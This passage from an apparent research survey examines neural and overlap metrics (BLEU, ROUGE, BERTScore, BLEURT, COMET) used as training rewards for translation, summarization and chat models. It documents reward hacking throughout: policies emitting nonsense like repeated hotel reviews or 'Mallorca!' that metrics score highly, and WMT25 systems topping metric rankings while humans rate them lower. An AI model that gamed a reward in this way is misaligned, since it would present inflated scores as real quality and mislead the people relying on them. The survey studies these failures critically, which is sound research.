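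To test how far a reward model could be optimized, Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies against an earlier version of theirs with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers preferred the summaries when the policies moved slightly away from the SFT model, but as they moved further, quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising. One policy, about 250 nats from the SFT model, began its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries used many of the same phrases, whatever the post was about, and often ended with "pls halp".

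These summaries are bad, but they still convey roughly what the posts were about, which the METEOR-trained stories did not. The KL penalty kept the final policies away from this region. In OpenAI's experience with summarization, a policy could typically move about 10 nats from the SFT model before true quality started to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used one fixed reward model in place of people to label the training data for other reward models. They found that true reward, as measured by the fixed model, followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N selection, and that both curves changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model.

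## Neural similarity metrics as rewards for translation and summarization, 2019 to 2026

A reward model needs human judgments of the task at hand, which are slow and expensive to collect. Neural similarity metrics offered a cheaper alternative. They still compare an output with a reference text, so existing datasets are enough, but they score meaning instead of counting shared words. "And." and the other fragments that had earned rewards under ROUGE should score almost nothing, and a good paraphrase should get the credit it misses under ROUGE. Researchers hoped that a policy could then raise its score only by writing something closer in meaning to the reference.

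### A semantic reward for translation

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, built a neural similarity reward for translation. In one of their examples, the reference text is "All that stuff sure does take a toll." BLEU gives 26 to the translation "None of this takes a toll", which has the opposite meaning, and only 19 to "All of this is certain to take its toll". Their similarity score, SIM, gives the first translation 55 and the second 77.

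SIM averages the vectors of all the word pieces in a sentence and takes the cosine between the output's average and the reference text's average. Wieting and colleagues trained the vectors on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases. For a sentence $s$, its paraphrase $s'$ and a similar sentence $t$ that is not a paraphrase, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \cos(s, s') + \cos(s, t)\big),$$

which reaches zero once the paraphrase is closer to $s$ than $t$ is, by a margin of $\delta$.

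An average ignores word order. The scramble from the minister example, "the the minister vote after resigned", contains exactly the words of its reference text, so its SIM is a perfect 1. Writing the reference text out twice also leaves the average unchanged and scores 1. In early experiments, nothing in the reward stopped the translator from producing long sentences that repeated words. A penalty on long outputs alone then favored short ones, so the final reward, SimiLe, penalizes any difference between the output's length $n$ and the reference text's length $m$:

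$$\text{SimiLe} = \Big(e^{\,1 - \max(m,n)/\min(m,n)}\Big)^{1/4} \cdot \text{SIM}.$$

The penalty is mild. An output that is 50% too long loses 12% of its score.

Since SimiLe doesn't measure grammar, Wieting and colleagues relied on the SFT loss to keep translations grammatical, giving it a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 alongside minimum risk training. Scrambled translations were also unlikely because each sentence had only eight candidates, all of them translations to which the model already assigned high probability.

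Researchers trained models to translate four languages into English. Human translators then scored 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well each output conveyed the information in the reference text.

| Source language | BLEU: SFT | BLEU: BLEU reward | BLEU: SimiLe reward | Human: SFT | Human: BLEU reward | Human: SimiLe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
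| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on SimiLe raised BLEU scores more than training on BLEU did in all four languages, probably because BLEU often gives different candidates the same score. When Wieting and colleagues compared pairs of candidate translations for the same German sentence, the two had identical BLEU scores about 15% of the time and identical SimiLe scores about 1% of the time.

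The human ratings are less impressive. A score of 1 on this scale means the translation has the right topic but a different meaning, so these systems translated poorly whichever reward they were trained with. SimiLe's advantage over SFT was statistically significant only for Russian. The BLEU-trained systems did slightly worse than SFT in three of the four languages.

For Turkish, SimiLe training produced the highest BLEU and the highest SIM, yet people rated its translations lowest, significantly below both alternatives. Repetition was again a serious problem, despite the length penalty. In one example of repetition, the reference is "We are talking about the 21st century: servants", and the SimiLe-trained system wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants." Wieting and colleagues suspect that the reward works only if the translator starts out good enough. Turkish did have the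 lowest starting BLEU, but four languages are too few to establish a threshold, and the Czech system started less than three points higher.

### BERTScore as a reward for summaries

In the same month, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, replaced ROUGE-L with BERTScore in the self-critical training that Paulus and colleagues had used. They tried the new reward with and without an SFT loss. The table shows their results on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The last column gives the share of five-word sequences in the summaries that were repeats, which the paper reports for three of the models.

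| Training | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 29.46 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 60.11 | 33.89 | – |
| ROUGE-L reward and SFT | 61.38 | 33.07 | 67% |
| BERTScore reward and SFT | 66.64 | 31.28 | 26% |
| BERTScore reward alone | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22% |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore, while training on BERTScore raised both scores. Judges compared summaries from the model trained on BERTScore alone with those from the model trained on ROUGE-L and SFT. They found the BERTScore model's summary more fluent in 54% of cases and less fluent in 32%, and more relevant in 49% and less relevant in 39%. On a second dataset, of one-sentence summaries, they also favored the BERTScore model more often for both fluency and relevance.

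Training with BERTScore as the reward kept the text readable without an SFT loss, whereas training with ROUGE-L alone had badly damaged readability in 2017. One reason may be that BERT's word vectors depend on context. The word "and" gets a different vector when it is a whole sentence than when it is in the middle of one, so it matches the reference text less closely. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, writing "euro euro" instead of "euro" at the end of a headline lowered BERTScore from 96.6 to 95.1 and left ROUGE-L unchanged.

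The comparison is somewhat biased toward BERTScore because Li and colleagues left out Paulus and colleagues' rule against repeating three-word sequences. As a result, two-thirds of the three-word sequences in the ROUGE model's summaries were repeats. The judges' preferences show that BERTScore was the better reward under these conditions, but not whether it improved on SFT, because the judges never saw the SFT model's summaries.

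### One hotel review for every sentence

BERTScore and SIM use networks that were not trained on human ratings of translations. Metrics trained on such ratings match human judgments more closely, so they might make better rewards. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), using six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore and the four in the table.

| Metric | How it scores an output |
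|---|---|
| BARTScore | Measures how probable a text-writing network, BART, finds the output given the reference text, and the reverse |
| BLEURT | Predicts a human rating from the output and the reference text |
| COMET | Predicts a human rating from the source, the output and the reference text |
| UniTE | Predicts a human rating, with or without the source |

They used SFT to train translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then continued each model with minimum risk training on one metric at a time, with 12 candidates per sentence and no SFT loss, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

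Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to output a hotel review for almost any English sentence. One review says roughly that the location was excellent and that the staff were largely obliging and, where necessary, "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word but would mean something like "helphelpful". It then repeats these points. Two versions of this review, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test set outputs.

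Yan and colleagues call a sentence a universal translation if BLEURT rates it highly whatever the reference text is. One such sentence scores 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". A translation model that finds such a sentence can score highly without using its input.

Training a German-to-English translation model on BARTScore produced a different kind of nonsense. The two most common outputs, which together appeared 278 times, repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

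BLEURT did not fail everywhere, as the changes in each direction show.

| Direction | BLEURT (the reward) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

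(COMET can be negative, so it can fall by more than 100%.) The translators into English did not collapse, but they barely raised BLEURT, and their best versions came after 100 to 550 training steps. The English–German translator kept raising its BLEURT score for 5,750 steps. Training into English may never have produced a bad translation that BLEURT scores highly, even if such translations exist.

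BARTScore did worse, with BLEU falling by at least 98% in five of the six directions and by 8% in the sixth, Finnish to English. For translations out of English, the experiment used a version of BARTScore that compares the output with the source sentence, so only the results for translation into English involve comparison with a reference text.

BERTScore and COMET caused no collapse in any translation direction. For BERTScore, this is partly because training had little effect. The reward rose by less than 1% in every direction, and training peaked within 300 steps. COMET rose more, by 1.5% to 16.5%, and UniTE also rose in every direction, while BLEU fell by 3% to 15%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the translations moved closer to the references in meaning while using different words. That is possible, but COMET and UniTE are built on the same language network and both predict human ratings,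 so they may miss the same errors. The paper has no human ratings of its own to settle the question.

### Where universal translations come from

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel reviews to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many reviews with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translator could easily produce more of them. BLEURT's training data includes many artificial examples, and they suspect that these carry over the same bias from translation corpora.

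The reviews in the corpus explain why the nonsense is about hotels, but not why it scores so highly on BLEURT. The German-to-English translator learned from the same corpus, including the reviews, and did not collapse. The English-to-Chinese translator learned from a different corpus and did collapse, but the paper doesn't trace that failure to the data. Removing the reviews and training again, or retraining BLEURT on more balanced data, would have tested the explanation directly. The split in the table also suggests that BLEURT may be less reliable for languages other than English, which the paper doesn't test.

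They explain that BARTScore fails in these cases because it uses a text's probability to measure its quality, and repetitive text is easy to predict. Suppose BART gives the first "Mallorca!" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each later one a probability of 95%. Over 20 copies, the average log-probability is −0.51. A good translation in which each word has a probability of 30% scores lower, with an average of −1.20.

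This second explanation is stronger because Hosking and Riedel's question generator also became repetitive when its reward was a language model's probabilities. Yan and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reverse probability, the probability of the reference text given the output. Repetition should not raise this reward, but training exposed another loophole, a fixed string of words that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

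### Mixing rewards to prevent collapse

Both of the paper's remedies add information about individual words. One is the familiar mixture with SFT. In English–German training with BLEURT as the reward, giving the SFT loss 40% or 60% of the weight kept BLEU and BERTScore steady and improved scores on the metrics trained on human ratings. Stopping early was an alternative because, before it collapsed, the translator trained on BLEURT alone had gained more in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the mixture did, though it had lost some BLEU and BERTScore.

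The other remedy combines two metrics in one reward. A hotel review that wrongly scores well on BLEURT has few word vectors that match those of "123", so BERTScore gives it a low score. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT prevented the collapse. With COMET added, COMET and UniTE scores both rose by about 14.5%.

Yan and colleagues confirm the fix by measuring the entropy of the outputs, which reflects how varied they are. Under BLEURT alone it was 6.58 bits, the entropy of about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the reference texts. But 11.55 is the highest value possible for 3,003 sentences, so it shows only that almost every output was different. The stable BLEU and BERTScore results are better evidence that the outputs were still translations. All of these tests were only from English to German, and the second combination used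 COMET in both the reward and the evaluation.

A universal translation gets a far higher score than it deserves. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for cases where metrics penalize translations too heavily. They searched for small edits to German–English translations that lowered BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation, then asked people to rate how much meaning the edited sentences had lost. In one case, changing "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by 1.0. The metric fell significantly further than the human ratings in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, year and type of edit.

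The search exaggerates the problem because it kept only edits that strongly changed a metric's score. Even a metric with purely random errors would seem to penalize edits too heavily on a sample chosen that way. Such errors still matter for training, because when all the candidate translations of a sentence are good, the effect of a single word on the score can determine which of them training reinforces.

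### Language models trained on COMET and its relatives

After DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason about mathematics, translation researchers adopted the same method. They had no checker for correct translations, so they used metrics as rewards. *R1-T1* (2025) rewards a model's final translation with its COMET score against a reference text. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) lists several more systems that combine GRPO with COMET, BLEU or a model's ratings of its own translations.

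*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards directly. The researchers started from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and did no SFT on translation first. For each of about 13,000 training examples, the model wrote eight outputs, each with some reasoning followed by a translation between markers. An output in the wrong format got a reward of −3. Otherwise the reward was 1 plus BLEU, COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two.

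COMETKiwi, a metric related to COMET, scores a translation using only the source sentence and the translation itself, with no reference text. Comparing it with BLEU therefore also shows the effect of no longer rewarding similarity to a reference. XCOMET, which does use the reference text, served only for evaluation. The table gives the scores for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Model | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
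|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| After training on BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| After training on COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| After training on both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 39.82 | 68.05 | 75.17 |
| GPT-4o | 41.13 | 69.01 | 75.43 |

Every reward produced large gains, and none of these models started producing nonsense. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to follow the instructions and the format, which untuned models do poorly. Each model gained most on a metric that was part of its reward. Training on BLEU slightly lowered XCOMET. In Chinese-to-English translation, it raised the larger model's BLEU score from 18.2 to 23.6 but lowered its COMETKiwi score from 68.3 to 65.4.

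The model in the COMETKiwi row probably learned to produce text that scores well on COMETKiwi, rather than to translate better than GPT-4o. After training on 13,000 examples, this 3-billion-parameter model scores higher than GPT-4o on both neural metrics, but its BLEU is 17 points lower. The XCOMET score is weak additional evidence of better translation, because both metrics belong to the same family and were developed by Unbabel. Adding BLEU to the reward reduced the gain on the neural metrics and, unexpectedly, produced a higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone.

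*DeepTrans* (2025) also questions these rewards, arguing that COMET is poorly calibrated as a training goal and citing earlier evidence that it evaluates literary translation badly. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a reward that combines scores from XCOMET and a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, with a measure of how many key words, such as technical terms, the translation shares with the reference text. Late in training, the models tended to repeat themselves, which threatened to make training collapse, so the developers penalized repetition. COMET had caused no collapse in Yan and colleagues' short runs, but a reward built around its successor, XCOMET, evidently needed some protection in longer training.

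### First by metric, lower by human judgment

The best test of metric-trained translators comes from the translation competition at WMT, an annual conference. In 2025 the organizers ranked the systems by automatic metrics in August and by human evaluation in November. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the August ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

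The automatic ranking put the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. In the human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT usually came lower (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The table shows six pairs. The metric rank combines five metrics, and its best possible value is 1.0. The human score runs from 0 to 100.

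| From English into | Metric rank: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Metric rank: Gemini | Human score: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |

The organizers think the reason may be that Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with GRPO on XCOMET and DeepSeek-V3's scores, the same combination that Tencent's report describes. The ranking used five metrics. One was a smaller version of XCOMET, and two were language models scoring translations with the same family of prompts, so three of the five closely resembled the reward. The competition included no version of the system without this training, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

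Even after training on metrics, the 7-billion-parameter system beat every other small open system in 10 language pairs and came close to Gemini in several. Its metric scores correctly indicated that it was good, but they did not accurately measure how good. These results also don't show how much of its quality came from the metric rewards and how much from the rest of its training.

Systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations also ranked better on metrics than in human evaluation. One such system, Laniqo, had a slightly better metric rank than Anthropic's Claude 4 for English to Italian (7.6 against 8.4), but human raters gave its translations 53.4 and Claude's 72.1.

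The widest gap was in Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT again ranked first by metrics but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1, with a metric rank of 6.7, got 77.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics would probably miss this error because they usually get no information about the target language. Some systems without Shy-hunyuan-MT's rewards scored just as badly, so its training probably didn't cause the mistake. But the training couldn't have corrected it either if the reward also didn't distinguish between the two kinds of Arabic.

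The way researchers validate metrics can hide such gaps. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) separates adequacy (whether a translation preserves the meaning) from fluency (whether it reads well), and finds that WMT's standard test of metrics favors those that concentrate on adequacy. CometKiwi, which leans considerably toward adequacy, beats a version of Google's more balanced MetricX on the standard test but loses to it on a test that weighs the two qualities evenly. A developer who picks the metric with the best validation results may therefore pick a reward that does little to protect fluency.

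Some teams have since changed how they use metrics to choose translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates with one another in a round-robin vote instead of scoring each separately. Its choices correlated much better with human judgments than those of the usual metric-based methods.

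## The return of BLEU and ROUGE as rewards for large language models, 2025

While translation researchers were replacing BLEU with neural metrics, others brought it back to train language models to answer whatever a user asks. Reference texts had become cheap by then. Chang and colleagues spent about $350 to have several strong language models each answer 50,000 instructions. BLEU can also score an answer up to 48 times faster than a reward model.

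Two 2025 papers that share an author, Yapei Chang, reached opposite conclusions about rewarding language models for matching reference texts. Chang and colleagues found that GRPO with a BLEU reward improved language models nearly as much as GRPO with a reward model. Li and colleagues (not the group that trained summarizers on BERTScore in 2019) found that GRPO with ROUGE-L or BERTScore lowered the quality of a model's answers, as judged by GPT-4.

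### How often BLEU picks the answer people prefer

Chang and colleagues began with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They left out ties and very short or long texts, and had language models write reference answers to 889 of the remaining questions. They then counted how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Method | Agreement with users |
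|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, references by five models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, which would rank it below the smaller one. With a single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well.

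In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments, ROUGE matched people's preferences only 58% of the time. Chat answers are probably easier to rank by overlap, because the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different chatbots and one is often plainly better. Dropping the ties also removes the hardest cases. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The preferred answer shared the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference text, so it had a BLEU score of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other answer.

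But agreement on ordinary pairs of answers had poorly predicted what happens when models are trained to raise a score, so Chang and colleagues also trained models with BLEU as the reward.

### Training base models on BLEU

They started mainly from *base models*, which have learned to predict general text but have not been separately trained to follow instructions. The procedure had three steps.

1. Take 50,000 instructions with reference answers from Tülu 3, a public collection. Most were writing tasks. People had written 45% of the reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.
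2. Have the base model answer every instruction, and keep the 5,000 answers with the lowest BLEU as the hard cases.
3. Train on those 5,000 instructions once with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each and using BLEU as the reward.

For comparison, they also trained models with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random numbers as rewards, and with SFT on the same reference texts. Meta's Llama 3.1 followed instructions so poorly that they first trained it with SFT on all 50,000 examples. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, graded by the language model GPT-4.1-mini.

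| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, using BLEU as the reward produced most of the improvement that the reward model did. Random rewards barely improved that model and harmed the smaller one, so the information in BLEU mattered. In Choshen and colleagues' translation run, by contrast, a constant reward had worked as well as BLEU.

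But supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the same number of steps did better than training with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Training directly on the reference texts had also done better in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation experiments.

The base models made many mistakes that BLEU could detect. Asked for headlines about renewable bio-energy, one wrote a programming exercise about counting fruit, partly in Korean. The BLEU-trained model wrote four headlines. An answer on the wrong subject shares few word sequences with any sensible reference text, so BLEU easily separates it from a relevant one.

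The gains also depended on choosing instructions that the model handled badly. Training on the 1,000 hardest instructions gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 chosen at random and 33.4 for the 1,000 easiest, which was slightly below the starting model. When a model's answers already resemble the reference texts, much of the remaining difference in BLEU probably comes only from wording.

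Some of what the models learned can't have come from BLEU. After training with BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", an opening that appears in fewer than 1% of the reference texts. After training with the reward model, it began 35% with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified habits already latent in the base model.

They also counted how many factual claims in the 7-billion-parameter models' answers a web search could support. The BLEU-trained model scored higher than the SFT model on all three sets of questions, and higher than the version trained with a reward model on two. An answer can score well on this measure and still be wrong. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named a woman who had died and gave a wrong birth date, but most of its claims counted as supported, including several about the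 wars she had lived through.

### A human comparison with 120 answers

Two of the paper's authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 120 instructions. They had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

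Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good, but these figures count every tie in favor of BLEU. If the models were equal and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, BLEU's expected figure would be 60%, not 50%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model answer in 47.5% of cases, so the reward model won more often than BLEU unless that annotator judged 5% or fewer of the pairs to be ties.

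The annotators also often disagreed. On the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, their agreement was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also did not include the SFT model.

An outside evaluation, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), was less favorable. It compared the released BLEU-trained models with its own models, which were trained with a strong reward model. On four benchmarks of chat and creative writing, the Qwen model trained with BLEU averaged 19.7, against 30.2 for the one trained with the reward model. For Llama, the averages were 11.6 and 24.0. The two groups of models were trained on different data, and the reward-model versions were also trained to write out a plan before answering, so the reward may account for only part of the gap.

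### ROUGE and BERTScore on instruction-tuned models

Li and colleagues started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. Their 29,536 training examples came from three sources: a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, an older OpenAI model's answers to instructions, and documents, mostly from the web, that a language model had written instructions to match. For example, the reference text for "Explain how Venezuela raised its minimum wage" is a news report.

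Besides ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, they tried a reward of their own, PrefBERT. This is a small network that reads the reference text and the output together and predicts a quality rating. From a vector $\mathbf{h}$ for the pair, it computes

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Its training data consists of about 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5, and training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{r}$ and the rescaled rating. PrefBERT still compares an output with a reference text, but it has learned from examples which differences matter.

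GPT-4 rated each model's answers to about 3,300 test instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the authors also rated the larger models' answers to 150 instructions, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Training | GPT-4: 3 billion | GPT-4: 1.5 billion | Human: 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 2.47 | 3.23 |
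| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.36 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 3.79 | 2.55 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 2.57 | 1.93 |

Training on either standard similarity score lowered both models' GPT-4 ratings, and the drop was much larger for the smaller model. GPT-4 rated 39% of the smaller model's answers 4 or 5 before training, 9% after training on ROUGE-L, and 7% after training on BERTScore.

### Judges and training length

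People rated the larger model slightly higher after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore, which does not confirm the decline, but the difference is too small to mean much with 150 instructions. GPT-4 had also rated the reward-model version highest of the 3-billion-parameter models, while people rated it well below the starting model. The reward-model version's answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model, and the annotators found them bloated.

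A preference for long answers can't explain much of GPT-4's low ratings for the models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, because their answers averaged 182 and 180 words. It may have raised the ratings of the model trained with PrefBERT, whose answers averaged 258 words and used headings, lists or similar formatting 81% of the time, up from 29%. These answers also tended to contain self-praise, such as the promise of a breakdown "seamlessly intertwining functionality, clarity, and depth". GPT-4 rated the PrefBERT model 0.39 points above the starting model, while people rated it 0.15 points above. Even the human figure is uncertain, because the PrefBERT model's published overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three sources, and an average can't be lower than all the values it combines.

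The conclusion about the larger model therefore depends on the judge. GPT-4's ratings of the smaller model fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This decline is probably real, but nobody collected human ratings to confirm it.

The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Base models, one with added SFT | Instruction-tuned models |
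| Reference texts | Written by people and language models for instructions | Reddit answers, older model's answers, documents |
| Answers sampled in training | 40,000 | About 118,000 |
| Main rewards | BLEU | ROUGE-L and BERTScore |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4, with the reference text in view |

Too little training can't explain Li and colleagues' results, since they sampled about three times as many answers as Chang and colleagues. Chang and colleagues' run on 1,000 hard instructions, with 8,000 sampled answers, worked as well as their main one. Too much training is harder to rule out, because neither paper reports benchmark scores at intermediate stages. In Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter run, ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05, so the model's answers hardly moved closer to the reference texts. BERTScore rose by 0.25. Li and colleagues call both changes minimal, but 0.25 is large for BERTScore,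 which normally stays within a narrow range.

The choice between BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore does not seem to matter much. Chang and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 34.3 to 44.2 by training it on BERTScore with five references, and to 41.6 with a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), a ROUGE reward also improved a model's explanations over the baseline.

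### Reference texts worse than the model's own answers

SFT tests the reference texts directly, because it trains a model to write like them. It improved every starting model in Chang and colleagues' experiments, but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's rating by a full point in Li and colleagues' experiments. One of the fine-tuned model's answers, to a question about the Big Bang, began and ended with "We don't know." Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the casual and sometimes inaccurate answers on Reddit.

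The results for each source support that explanation, at least for the smaller model.

| Source of reference texts | Before training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.61 | 2.66 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| Documents | 2.26 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 2.15 |
| Older OpenAI model | 3.44 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.33 |

Both the similarity rewards and SFT lowered the ratings by far the most on Reddit questions. On the other two sources, SFT hardly changed the ratings, while the similarity rewards lowered them by 0.3 to 0.4 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE-L lowered the ratings by about 0.2 points on each source, so the Reddit texts can't fully explain the drop.

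PrefBERT used the same reference texts, and training with it raised the ratings GPT-4 gave on all three sources. A poor reference text can therefore still produce a useful reward if the scoring network has learned what makes an answer good. ROUGE only measures word overlap with the reference, so it rewards matching a Reddit answer's vague wording as much as matching its content.

Well-written reference texts are not enough either. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 hard instructions with different sets of references.

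| Author of the reference texts | Benchmark average after training |
|---|---|
| People and models (the original Tülu 3 references) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from a small Llama model worked almost as well as those from Claude. Gemini, which ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, produced the worst references, and training on them barely changed the average score. The most likely reason is that Gemini's answers were too long. They averaged 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, and the model being trained could write at most 512.

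This could distort training through BLEU's brevity penalty. Against a 670-word reference, a 300-word answer keeps 29% of its precision score and a 400-word answer keeps 51%. The extra 100 words would raise BLEU by three-quarters even if they matched the reference no better than the rest. Against a 300-word reference, adding those words would not improve the penalty. The paper doesn't report how long the resulting answers were, and Gemini's answers may also differ in style, so a run with shortened Gemini references would have been a useful check.

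Length doesn't explain the decline in Li and colleagues' experiments. Their reference texts averaged 185 words, close to the 194 that the 3-billion-parameter model already wrote.

### The starting model

Whether a reference text is good enough depends on the model that learns from it. A base model that answers a request for headlines with a programming exercise can improve by imitating almost any relevant answer, while an instruction-tuned model may already write better than a Reddit user. Chang and colleagues used weaker starting models and, judging by SFT, better references than Li and colleagues, so we can't tell from their results which of the two made the difference.

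Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, come closer to separating them. At Huawei, they trained two base models and one instruction-tuned model with the same settings on the same 10,000 instructions, using references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5 base, 3 billion | Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion |
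|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keyword and style reward | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

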